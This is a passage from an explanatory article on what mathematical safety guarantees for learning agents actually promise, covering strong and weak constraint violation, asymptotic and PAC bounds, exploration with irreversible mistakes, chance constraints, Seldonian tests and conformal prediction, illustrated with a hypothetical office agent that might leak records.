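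Earlier algorithms also used margins, but only to make the total margin across all episodes offset the total violations. That works for weak regret but not for strong regret, where a margin left over in one episode can't offset a violation in another. Zuo and colleagues instead worked out how fast each source of error shrinks and made the margin shrink no faster. After a start-up phase, the margin covers nearly all of the error in each episode, and the few remaining violations add up to a roughly constant total.

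This reduces the agent's reward. Its total shortfall compared with the best safe policy grows like *K*^(5/6), while the shortfall for the method of Stradi and colleagues grows like √*K*. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to *k*^(−1/6), so halving it takes about 64 times as many episodes.

The constant may also be very large. The proof allows a violation in every episode of the start-up phase, and the length of that phase grows at least as fast as the ninth power of the number of steps per episode. For five steps, that factor alone is about 2 million. The office agent would need more than five years to complete that many episodes, and the theorem may give no useful limit on violations until the start-up phase ends.

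In experiments with 20 states, FlexDOME kept violations near zero from episode to episode, while the total for two rival methods kept growing. But the researchers had multiplied the margin by 0.00001, because the theoretical one was too cautious to be practical. The results are good evidence that a shrinking margin helps, but weaker evidence for the theorem, because its proof relies on the full margin.

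### What the rates mean at 10,000 episodes

Zuo and colleagues compare the growth rates of strong violation, including one from a 2024 algorithm by Kitamura and colleagues. The table gives the value of each rate at 10,000 episodes, without the constants and logarithms in the actual bounds. The constants depend on problem size and can be large.

| Algorithm | Growth of strong violation | At 10,000 episodes | Guarantee for last policy | Policy with room to spare |
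|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | √*K* | 100 | No | Known in advance |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | *K*^0.93 | 5,248 | Yes | Must exist |
| Kitamura and colleagues, 2024 | *K*^(6/7) | 2,683 | Yes | Must exist |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | √*K* | 100 | No | Must exist |
| Zuo and colleagues, 2026 | Nearly constant | Not set by *K* | Yes | Must exist |

After 10,000 episodes, the agent that violates the limit by 1 in every second episode has a strong regret of 5,000, so a bound of 5,248 doesn't rule it out. All these bounds are sublinear, meaning they grow more slowly than *K*, so the average violation per episode eventually approaches zero. The number of episodes this takes varies a great deal. To bring the average down to 0.01, a √*K* bound needs 10,000 episodes, a *K*^(6/7) bound needs 10¹⁴, and a *K*^0.93 bound needs more than 10²⁸. At 1,000 tasks a day, the office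 agent would take about 270 million years to complete 10¹⁴ episodes. These are worst-case bounds, and in their simulations Müller and colleagues saw much faster improvement than their theorem guarantees.

A bound on strong regret also caps how many episodes can go far over the limit. If the total is at most 100, at most 1,000 episodes can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. A bound on weak regret doesn't cap this number. Even with the strong regret bound of 100, all 10,000 episodes could exceed the limit by 0.01.

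All the algorithms in the table are for small, finite problems, where the agent can keep separate statistics for every state and action. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) proved last-iterate guarantees for some problems with very many states in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*. For small problems, they also reduced the number of episodes needed to bring the last policy within a distance *g* of the target, from the order of 1/*g*¹⁴ in the 2024 analysis to 1/*g*⁶. If *g* is 0.1 and constants are ignored, that is a reduction from 100 trillion episodes to a million.

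Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, achieved √*K* strong violation even when the limits on behaviour change from one episode to the next. They don't need a policy that meets the limits with room to spare, though some policy must still meet the limit in every episode. Their theorem also assumes that rewards, costs and the effects of actions are linear in features the designers know beforehand, and that the agent learns the full reward and cost functions after each episode. An office agent built on a language model doesn't fit these assumptions, because its states include every email and file it might read, and nobody has a list of features that makes the consequences of its actions linear.

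### How people misread "zero violation"

An algorithm with "sublinear violation" or "zero violation" can still have unsafe episodes. "Sublinear" describes only how the total violation grows, and a sublinear total can include thousands of violations. Zuo and colleagues note that earlier algorithms with zero or near-constant violation achieved it under the weak measure. If an agent exceeds the limit by 0.9 in each of its first 1,000 episodes and then stays 0.1 below it for the next 9,000, its weak violation is zero, but its strong violation is 900.

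The meaning of such a claim depends on whether violations can cancel, and on whether it covers every policy the agent used, the last one, or one drawn at random from all of them. Most of these theorems also allow a probability of up to δ that a learning run breaks the bound.

A strong regret of zero still allows unsafe episodes, because each *v*ₖ is an expected violation. An office agent that leaks 1,000 records in 2.5% of its tasks and none in the rest exactly meets an average limit of 25 records per task. Over 10,000 episodes, its strong regret would be zero, but it would leak 1,000 records about 250 times.

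## Safe eventually: guarantees that hold only in the limit

Theorems about learning agents often describe what happens as the number of episodes grows without end. One example is a theorem that the agent's policies converge to a safe one, if it comes without a rate. For the office agent, an asymptotic guarantee has this form:

> With probability 1, there is a task number *N* such that the agent never leaks after task *N*.

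Nobody knows *N*, and it can differ from run to run. (The UK AI Security Institute uses the phrase "asymptotic guarantee" differently, in an argument about debate between AI systems.)

Convergence to a safe policy doesn't guarantee that leaks ever stop. Suppose the chance of a leak in task *k* is 1/*k*, independently of other tasks. The chance shrinks to zero, so the policy converges to one that never leaks. But the expected number of leaks between task *n* and task 2*n* is about 0.7 however large *n* is, and with probability 1 there are infinitely many leaks. If the chance is 1/*k*² instead, the expected number of leaks over all time is about 1.6, and with probability 1 they eventually stop.

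### Safety and liveness

In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport divided claims about programs into safety properties (something bad never happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens). Alpern and Schneider formally defined liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that halts repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of executions.

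If an execution violates a safety property, it does so at some point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The agent never leaks" is a safety property, because one leak breaks it permanently. A liveness property can always still be satisfied by some continuation, whatever has happened so far. "Every request eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property, because a late reply can still arrive. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

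"The agent eventually stops leaking for good" is a liveness property, because after any number of leaks the agent could still stop for good. A vendor who promises that an agent will eventually be safe is therefore not promising a safety property in this technical sense. A promise with a deadline, such as "The agent never leaks after task 10,000", is a safety property, because a leak in task 10,001 would break it.

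### Why no incident counts against the claim

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, work out which properties an observer can settle from a finite record. Applied to the office agent, their definitions give these results:

| Claim | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never leaks | Yes | No |
| The agent eventually answers this request | No | Yes |
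| The agent doesn't leak in tasks 10,001 to 20,000 | Yes | Yes |
| The agent eventually stops leaking for good | No | No |

The last row follows from one of their counterexamples, which concerns the property that some event eventually stops happening forever. No finite record can establish whether this property holds. If the office agent leaks on day 400, the vendor can reply that *N* has not arrived yet, and can give the same reply on day 4,000. A clean record doesn't show that the leaks have stopped for good either, since the next one could come tomorrow.

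Records can still be evidence against a theorem's assumptions. If the theorem assumes that requests always arrive in the same mix, and the company sees in its logs that the mix is changing, it has evidence that the theorem doesn't apply and a reason not to rely on it. But the changing mix isn't evidence that the leaks will continue.

### Bounds on the number of mistakes

A known rate turns an "eventually" into something more useful. The classic form is a PAC bound, short for "probably approximately correct". Let the shortfall of an episode be the gap between the expected reward of the best policy and that of the policy the agent used. Researchers usually state these bounds for reward, but they apply to harm if the score counts nothing else. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, define a PAC bound for a chosen size *g* as follows:

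> With probability at least 1 − δ, at most *F* episodes have a shortfall greater than *g*.

*F* depends on the size of the problem and on *g* and δ. Suppose *F* is 1,000 when *g* is 0.1. The 1,000 mistakes could all come in the first week, or some could come in the tenth year. Any of them could be as bad as the problem allows. The agent could also fall short by 0.09 in every episode forever, and none of those episodes would count as a mistake. Dann and colleagues note that many PAC algorithms do something like this, because they stop learning once they find a policy within *g* of the best.

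Regret bounds limit the total shortfall, but this limit grows with the number of episodes, so an agent can keep making severe mistakes forever if they become rare enough.

Dann and colleagues therefore proposed Uniform-PAC, which limits the number of mistakes of every size at once. Suppose that at most 100/*g*² episodes may fall short by more than *g*, for every *g* above zero. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most 100 episodes fall short by more than 1, at most 10,000 by more than 0.1, and at most a million by more than 0.01. Uniform-PAC implies convergence, because for any *g* above zero only finitely many episodes fall short by more than *g*, and every episode after the last of these falls short by at most *g*. A limit of this form also implies a regret bound that grows like the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithms.

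Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a Uniform-PAC algorithm may still use a very bad policy in some late round, so the date of the last large mistake is unknown. Their stronger guarantee limits the shortfall in every round *t* by a quantity that shrinks as *t* grows. If the limit is 10/√*t*, for example, the company knows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall will be at most 0.1 in every round from round 10,000 on. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a rate faster than 1/√*t* on every problem. Algorithms that permanently discard options once the data show them to be worse can reach this rate, up to logarithmic factors. The popular "optimistic" algorithms, which favour whichever option could plausibly be best, can't reach it.

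### How long the known bounds take

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys the results since 2018. It uses "PAC" for a slightly different guarantee, that an algorithm will output a policy within *g* of the best after a stated number of episodes. This guarantee doesn't limit what the algorithm does during those episodes.

Researchers now know that, for problems with a finite list of states, the required number of episodes is on the order of *S* × *A* × *H*³ / *g*², ignoring logarithmic factors. Here *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *H* the number of steps per episode and *g* the allowed gap from the best total. Consider a toy office with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 steps per task, in which each step earns at most 1 point. If the constant is 1, the office agent would need about 1.25 billion tasks to get within 1 point of the best total,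 which would take more than 3,400 years at 1,000 tasks a day.

Bounds for larger problems replace the number of states with a measure of the problem's structure, such as the number of features that determine rewards and consequences. These bounds need assumptions that are hard to check. A common one, Bellman completeness, concerns the family of functions the algorithm uses to predict future reward. It requires that when the algorithm uses any function in the family to compute predictions for one step earlier, the result is also in the family. Steier writes that practitioners can rarely verify this, and warns that applying bounds for linear features to the features of a deep network can create false confidence. Proving Uniform-PAC guarantees for large neural networks under conditions that can be tested from data remains an open problem.

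One tool in the survey, the policy certificate, does address the policy in use. It is an upper bound on the current policy's shortfall, and the algorithm recalculates the bound from its data before each episode. Steier recommends deploying only when the certificate falls below the tolerated shortfall. If the bound stays large, the agent needs more data.

### Exploring until destroyed

Learning the best policy requires trying things whose results are unknown. Dann and colleagues show that, even with only two options, an agent that gives up on one after a finite number of tries has some chance of having given up on the better one, and that this chance is enough to make its expected regret grow in proportion to time. Continuing to try both options is acceptable if every mistake is survivable.

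*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that might be in any computable environment, meaning any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate to any desired precision. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy at a given moment is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, rescaled so that the highest possible value is 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best achievable value goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time goes to zero.

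The definition compares the agent with the best policy *from the agent's current position*. An agent stuck in a trap with no exit therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. In an example from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), one action leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"), and an agent that enters Hell still counts as optimal.

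The theorem assumes that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1, which would require near-maximal reward from some point on. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, which is Cohen and colleagues' term for losing every such opportunity to be destroyed.

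The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every plan infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tries some plan only five times in such a situation. Imagine a second environment that is identical except that the sixth try brings maximal reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it behaves the same in both, and in the second it passes up that reward every time the situation recurs. Each time, its value falls short of the best achievable value by a fixed amount, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any finite number of tries.

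If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries, and at most about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. Its chance of surviving infinitely many tries is zero. A similar result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but it covers only situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

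How much this matters for real agents depends partly on whether they need to be optimal in every computable environment. A child may wonder, as one of the researchers did, whether jumping from high enough would let him fly, and sensibly decide not to try. Similarly, an agent that starts with good reasons to rule out some environments doesn't have to test them. Even AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and maximises expected reward, is not asymptotically optimal, because it can decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

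The other question is whether "incapacitated" is the right word. The office agent would count as incapacitated with respect to leaks if the company stopped it from sending anything outside the building, which might be a sensible precaution. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability to be unable to destroy itself. That seems right for an agent with wide powers, but less so for one that files documents. In either case, the protection comes from the restriction, not from the agent's learning.

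The theorem is itself a claim about the limit. It gives no date for the agent's destruction, so no surviving agent refutes it.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It sometimes hands control to a mentor, such as a human expert, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. Otherwise it takes the actions that seem best given what it has learned. The researchers prove that the probability of handing over control goes to zero, because there is only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that Mentee's value in the limit is at least as high as the mentor's.

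Mentee was tested in a simulated 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received a higher average reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

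Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and Cohen and colleagues state that they can't guarantee the agent's safety overall. When Mentee acts on its own, it may generalise badly from what it has seen, with disastrous results. Its performance guarantee also holds only in the limit, and performance is still measured from whatever situation the agent has ended up in.

Plaut and colleagues improve on both points. Their agent asks for help in situations unlike any it has seen. They define regret as the gap between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so it includes all the reward lost by falling into a trap. They prove that both regret and the number of requests for help grow more slowly than time, even when mistakes are irreversible. The proof requires that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations, and the bound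 weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If describing a situation takes 10 numbers, halving the bound on average regret takes about 4 million times as many steps.

### Assuming that every mistake is reversible

Most learning theory avoids these difficulties by assuming that the agent can recover from anything. A common version of this assumption, often called ergodicity, is that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a weaker condition that is enough for some results. From any state, the agent must be able to reach the states where the best policy operates. A robot that can be permanently destroyed fails this condition. Other researchers assume that someone resets the agent periodically.

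Cohen and colleagues object that assuming all mistakes are reversible is unlike most simplifying assumptions. An algorithm designed for the wrong kind of random noise often performs only slightly worse, but one designed for a world without irreversible mistakes ignores the mistakes that matter most.

Whether the office agent can recover depends on what the state includes. Assuming that it can looks reasonable if the state includes only the mailbox and the calendar, since the agent then starts afresh with every task, but if the state also includes who has seen which files, a leak is permanent. A company could instead train the agent in a simulated office, where leaks harm nobody. Plaut and colleagues doubt that this is enough for general agents, because such agents will meet new situations once deployed. Another option is to require that the agent can always return to its safe starting state,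 an approach Wachi and colleagues trace to a 2012 algorithm.

### Safe during training or after it

A survey table by Wachi and colleagues separates guarantees that hold during training from guarantees that hold only after convergence. It lists 17 works on agents that learn by acting in their environment under a limit on expected total cost. Eleven have no theoretical safety guarantee, five have one only after convergence, and one has both. Guarantees during training are much more common for methods that limit the cost of every step with probability 1, and nine of the ten such works listed have them.

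The table also marks methods that learn from existing data as safe during training, but only because the agent doesn't act while it learns. Three of the six works it lists in this group have no guarantee after convergence. An office agent can't leak anything to an outsider while it trains on old emails, but it still might once it is in use.

The most common mistake is to cite a convergence theorem as evidence about the system now in use. Suppose a vendor proves that the office agent's policies converge to one that never leaks. The limit would be the same even if the first million policies leaked constantly, so the theorem is compatible with any behaviour during the agent's first million tasks, which take nearly three years. To learn anything about today's policy, the company needs either a bound that applies to the current episode, with its constants filled in, or a direct test of that policy.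 If the company stops training after 50,000 tasks and deploys the result, the theorem gives no guarantee about the deployed policy, because it assumes that training continues indefinitely.

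## Safe with high probability: what the probability refers to

A vendor who calls the office agent "99% safe" may mean that at most 1% of tasks contain a leak. But the vendor may also mean that some limit on leaks came from a testing method that gives correct limits 99% of the time. The first percentage describes the agent and comes from ε, the rate of harm that the guarantee tolerates. The second describes the method and comes from δ, the probability that the method gives a false limit. A complete claim states both, one inside the other:

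> P over data sets [ P over tasks (leak) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability ranges over the tasks that arrive, the words the model samples and the replies from the outside world, while the agent stays the same. The outer probability ranges over the data the vendor might have collected to train and test the agent. Once the vendor has an agent and a limit, the agent's leak rate is a fixed number, even if nobody knows it, so it is either within the limit or above it.

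The two probabilities also add up differently over a year. The risk ε arises again with every task, but δ arises only once, because a false limit is false for all tasks together. By Boole's inequality, the chance of any leak in the office agent's year is at most

> 365,000 × ε + δ

If ε is one in 36.5 million and δ is 5%, this comes to 1% + 5% = 6%. Making the agent safer can't bring the sum below 5% unless the company also reduces δ. If the limit is false, the company can't use it to tell how bad the year could be.

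### Limits on the chance that an episode goes wrong

Under a chance constraint, the probability that an episode contains any harm event is at most ε. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, require the agent to stay in a set of safe states for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − ε. They point out that this is stricter than an earlier definition, which applied to each step separately. For example, if an episode has 50 steps and each is unsafe with probability 1%, about 39% of episodes contain an unsafe step when the steps are independent, and up to 50% may when they are not.

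The episode also has to end, because an agent subject to unbounded random disturbances may be certain to leave any bounded safe region eventually. For this reason, Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, limit their guarantee to a fixed number of steps. Their guarantee also depends on a model of the environment learned from data, which they assume is accurate to within known error margins with a stated probability. It therefore has the nested form, where δ is the chance that the model's errors exceed those margins.

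Chance constraints are hard to train on directly. Standard algorithms improve sums of rewards or costs over the steps of an episode, and "at least one step was unsafe" is not a sum. Paternain and colleagues get round this by counting. Let *U* be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. Markov's inequality with a threshold of 1 gives

> P(*U* ≥ 1) ≤ E[*U*]

The right-hand side is the sum of each step's probability of being unsafe, which standard algorithms can handle. This sum equals the expected number of unsafe steps, so if training brings it down to ε, the chance constraint also holds.

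The reverse isn't true, so this method can reject agents that are safe enough. Suppose the limit is 1%, and one task in 1,000 exposes a file and leaves it exposed for 40 steps. Only 0.1% of tasks are unsafe, but the expected number of unsafe steps per task is 0.04, four times the limit. Paternain and colleagues can guarantee that a policy meeting the stricter limit exists only if some policy's risk per episode is at most ε divided by the number of steps. With 50 steps and an ε of 1%, that is 0.02%.

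### Building the limit into the cost

In November 2026, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used this bound to train robots. They number the steps of an episode from 0 to *T*, which makes *T* + 1 steps, and set the costs as follows:

> cost of an unsafe step = 1 − ε/(*T* + 1)
>
> cost of a safe step = −ε/(*T* + 1)

Every step subtracts ε/(*T* + 1), so an episode subtracts ε and its total cost is *U* − ε, where *U* is the number of unsafe steps. If the expected total cost is at most 0, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most ε, and so is the probability of an unsafe episode. With ε at 5%, a safe episode has a total cost of −0.05 and an episode with one unsafe step has a total cost of 0.95. It takes 19 safe episodes to balance one such unsafe episode, which is a rate of one unsafe episode in 20.

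In Safe RLHF, negative costs could offset harmful answers, but the credit here is harmless because it is the same in every episode and adds up to ε.

That stops being true with discounting, a common practice in which step *t* counts only γ^*t* as much as the first step, for some γ (gamma) below 1. Most of the credit then comes from early steps, and an unsafe step near the end hardly counts. Mestres and colleagues prove that the limit on unsafe episodes rises from ε to ε × κ, where κ (kappa) is the average of 1/γ^*t* over all steps. This increase disappears as γ approaches 1. Paternain and colleagues had already proved the case without discounting.

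In the robot experiments, however, γ was 0.99 and episodes lasted 500 steps for a humanoid robot and 1,000 for a drone. For the humanoid, ε was 0.1 and κ is about 30, so the theorem's upper limit on the probability of an unsafe episode is 3. For the drone, ε was 0.05 and the limit is about 115. Since no probability exceeds 1, neither limit guarantees anything. With the costs above, a humanoid that was unsafe at the last step of every episode would satisfy the constraint, because that step would add less than 0.007 to the total and the credit would subtract almost 0.02. The correction Mestres and colleagues give is to divide the allowance ε/(*T* + 1) by κ. This makes the allowance about 30 times smaller for the humanoid and about 2,300 times smaller for the drone.

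The training method worked well. In each round, the algorithm proposes an ordinary update to the policy. If it estimates that the update would break the constraint, it substitutes a nearby one that should satisfy it. The researchers trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation to walk, crawl and squat within limits such as a minimum height, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly between targets without hitting obstacles. The policies then ran on the real robots without further training.

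In simulation, the new method produced fewer episodes with a violation than PPO, a standard training algorithm, and earned similar task rewards for walking and for the drone. For squatting, PPO with a well-chosen penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well as the new method, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task. The researchers trained with a smoothed version of the cost because a single cost of 1 or 0 for the whole episode tended to stall learning. They acknowledge that the experiments don't meet some of the theorems' assumptions, including the required number of simulated episodes per update. The results therefore support using the cost as a training signal, but they don't establish that at most 10% of the humanoid's episodes are unsafe.

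A second theorem in the paper limits how far the policy can exceed the constraint at any point in training. This limit has a small probability of failing at each update, and these probabilities add up. The squatting run had about 6,000 updates, so for an overall δ of 5%, the chance of failure at each update can be at most one in 120,000. Meeting that requirement takes at most about three times as many simulated episodes per update as a 5% chance would, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. A very small δ is often easy to achieve, and it is no evidence that ε is small.

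### Testing a model before returning it

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, designed a family of algorithms around δ. They call them Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a measure of bad behaviour, *g*, which is above zero when a model is unacceptable, and chooses δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

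> P(*g*(model trained on the data) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

A typical Seldonian algorithm works in four steps:

1. Divide the data at random into a training part and a safety part.
2. Use the training part to choose one candidate model that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the safety part to calculate an upper limit on the candidate's *g*, by a statistical method whose limits are too low with probability at most δ.
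4. Return the candidate if the upper limit is at most zero. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The split matters because a search through many models tends to find one that looks good on the training data by luck. Thomas and colleagues considered but rejected accepting any model that seemed safe from the data with 95% confidence. If an algorithm tests 20 unsafe models at a δ of 5% and picks from those that pass, Boole's inequality gives an upper bound of 100% on the chance that it picks an unsafe one. Testing a single candidate on fresh data keeps the bound at 5%.

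In this formula, only the data are random, so the 5% refers to repetitions of the whole procedure. If many teams each collected their own data and ran the algorithm, at most about 5% would end up with an unacceptable model. Thomas and colleagues explain that a given model is either acceptable or not, so it makes no sense to give it a 95% probability of being acceptable.

In one of their experiments, which predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from entrance exams, three standard methods tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. The Seldonian versions kept the gap between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%. Another experiment adjusted insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never chose a treatment that made low blood sugar more common, while a standard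 algorithm often did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm kept the initial treatment when it had too little data, and could improve on it after one to five months of data.

### High confidence in an average

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies this procedure to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF, which limits a model's average harm score. Training limits a more pessimistic estimate, the average harm score plus a margin, so that the candidate will probably pass the later safety test. That test uses prompts set aside from training and calculates an upper limit on the candidate's average score with Student's t-test, which is approximately right for large samples.

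To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the procedure 30 times on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 training prompts and a δ of 10%. None of the 30 resulting models exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be about 4%, so the result is reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. But every candidate passed the safety test and none was unsafe, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

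In a second experiment, with the model Llama3.2-3B, the researchers tried five limits on the average score, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run. The researchers also had GPT-4 compare the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%, with ties in the rest.

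The test still limits only an average score from a learned cost model. The model from the Safe RLHF example, with half its answers at −16 and half at a harmful +10, would almost certainly pass a test with 4,000 prompts, the size of the safety set in the second experiment, even if δ were one in a million. More test data would make the company more certain of the average but would not make any answers safer. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and the researchers note that attackers or changing habits could break this assumption.

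The Seldonian framework does allow a better target. Thomas and colleagues suggest that *g* can be the probability of a bad outcome minus a threshold. For the office agent, *g* would be the probability that a task contains a leak, minus ε. The test would then count tasks with leaks instead of averaging scores, and passing would support the complete nested claim. A language model that gives harmful answers half the time would fail for any ε well below 50%.

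### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is another way to get a guarantee from a sample, and it needs very few assumptions. Suppose a filter gives each outgoing draft a suspicion score and holds back any draft that scores above a threshold. The company wants the filter to miss at most 5% of leaks, so it collects 999 drafts that contain leaks, scores them and sets the threshold at the 50th lowest score.

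Now a new draft with a leak arrives. If it comes from the same mix as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses it only if it takes one of the lowest 50 places, which has a 50/1,000, or 5%, chance of happening. A filter with poor scores will still catch 95% of leaks, but it will also hold back many harmless drafts.

This 5% is a single probability that covers both the 999 collected drafts and the new one. It doesn't limit the miss rate of the filter the company installs, which depends on which 999 drafts the company collected. That rate will usually lie between about 3.7% and 6.4%, and it is above 5% for nearly half of all possible collections. To make the nested claim with both ε and δ at 5%, the company would have to lower the threshold to the 39th lowest score.

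Like a limit on average harm, the guarantee can hold even when one group fares badly. Suppose 90% of leaks involve client records and 10% involve salary files. A filter that catches every client record but misses half the salary files has an overall miss rate of 5%, which meets the guarantee.

The company can fix this by setting a separate threshold for each kind of leak, if it has enough examples of each. It can't do this for every possible category, because narrower categories contain fewer examples. With fewer than 19 examples in a category, the method can guarantee a 5% miss rate only by holding back every draft in that category.

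### Of the models that pass, how many are safe?

A test with a δ of 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing an unsafe model. People often misread this to mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. If a developer trains 1,000 models with a method that produces only unsafe ones, and tests each on fresh data, up to about 50 will pass. All of these will be unsafe, even though the test worked as promised.

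The Seldonian guarantee holds in this case too, because "no solution found" counts as a safe outcome. The guarantee limits the share of all attempts that return an unsafe model, but not the share of returned models that are unsafe.

To work out that share, the company needs to know how many candidates were safe to begin with. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 are unsafe, and the test passes 5% of the unsafe models and 80% of the safe ones. Then 45 unsafe models and 80 safe ones pass, so 36% of the models that pass are unsafe. If only 100 of the 1,000 are unsafe, the same test passes 5 unsafe models and 720 safe ones, and the share is below 1%.

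The number of attempts matters for the same reason. If a vendor's models are always unsafe, and it keeps training and testing new ones on fresh data until one passes, it has up to a 64% chance of success within 20 attempts. A customer who sees only the final certificate can't tell it from one earned at the first attempt. The vendor could keep the overall risk at 5% by planning for 20 attempts and using a δ of 0.25% for each. (Checking the same data again and again as they accumulate causes a similar problem.)

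### How people read such statements

A confidence interval has the same logic as a safety test. It is a range calculated from data by a method whose ranges contain the true value in, say, 95% of repetitions. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) tested whether people in psychology understand this by surveying 442 first-year students who had not yet studied statistical inference, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at three Dutch universities.

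First-year students, master's students and researchers read about a professor who reports a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, and then marked six statements as true or false. All six were false. First-year students accepted 3.51 of them on average, master's students 3.24 and researchers 3.45. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six. One statement was that the true average has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. Accepting it is the same mistake as giving a model that passed a test a 95% chance of being safe, and 59% of the researchers and 58% of the first-year students accepted it. Researchers who rated their own statistical experience higher did no better.

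Critics objected that some of the statements are defensible on a looser reading, and that a list with no true statements makes errors more likely. A later survey that included statements its designers considered correct found similar confusion.

People misunderstand ε for a different reason. A percentage is often given without saying what it is a percentage of. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% chance of rain tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. To meteorologists, it means that at least a trace of rain falls on three out of ten days that follow conditions like today's. New York was the only city where a majority chose this meaning. People in each of the four European cities rated it the least appropriate, and Europeans preferred "30% of the time", followed by "in 30% of the area".

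The psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues found similar mistakes among 450 college students. She estimates that only about half of people understand such forecasts correctly, according to the article *20 chance of rain 100 chance of innumeracy*.

Neither rain study covered AI, but "99% safe" also fails to state what the percentage refers to. A reader could take it to mean 99% of tasks, 99% of the steps in a task, 99% of users or 99% of the leaks that a filter should catch. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend that experts always state the class of events a probability refers to. For the office agent, a vendor could write: "Out of every million tasks like last quarter's, we expect at most ten to contain a leak. The method we used to calculate this limit gives one that is too low at most once in 20 uses, and this was our third attempt."

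## Safe in every episode and at every step

A chance constraint accepts bad episodes if they are rare enough. Stricter limits must hold with probability 1 under the assumed model. Let *c*ₕ be the cost of step *h* in an episode of *H* steps. For the office agent, this could be the number of confidential records that the step exposes. Three such limits are common:

> Total cost of every episode: P(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_H ≤ *d*) = 1
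>
> Cost of every step: P(*c*ₕ ≤ *d* for every step *h*) = 1
>
> Running total at every step: P(*c*₁ + … + *c*ₖ ≤ *d* for every step *k*) = 1

The limit on the running total is an anytime constraint. (In statistics, "anytime" describes bounds that hold however often people look at the data.)

With *d* at 10, an agent that exposes 3 records at each of 50 steps meets the limit on every step but exposes 150 records in total. A limit on the running total differs from a limit on the episode's total only if costs can be negative, for example if the agent gets credit for removing a salary file it had put in a shared folder. Otherwise the running total never falls, so the two limits are the same.

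McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car on a long trip. The fuel burned is the cost, the tank's capacity is the limit, and refuelling is a negative cost. A car that has enough fuel on average can still run out between two towns.

### A map of seven formulations

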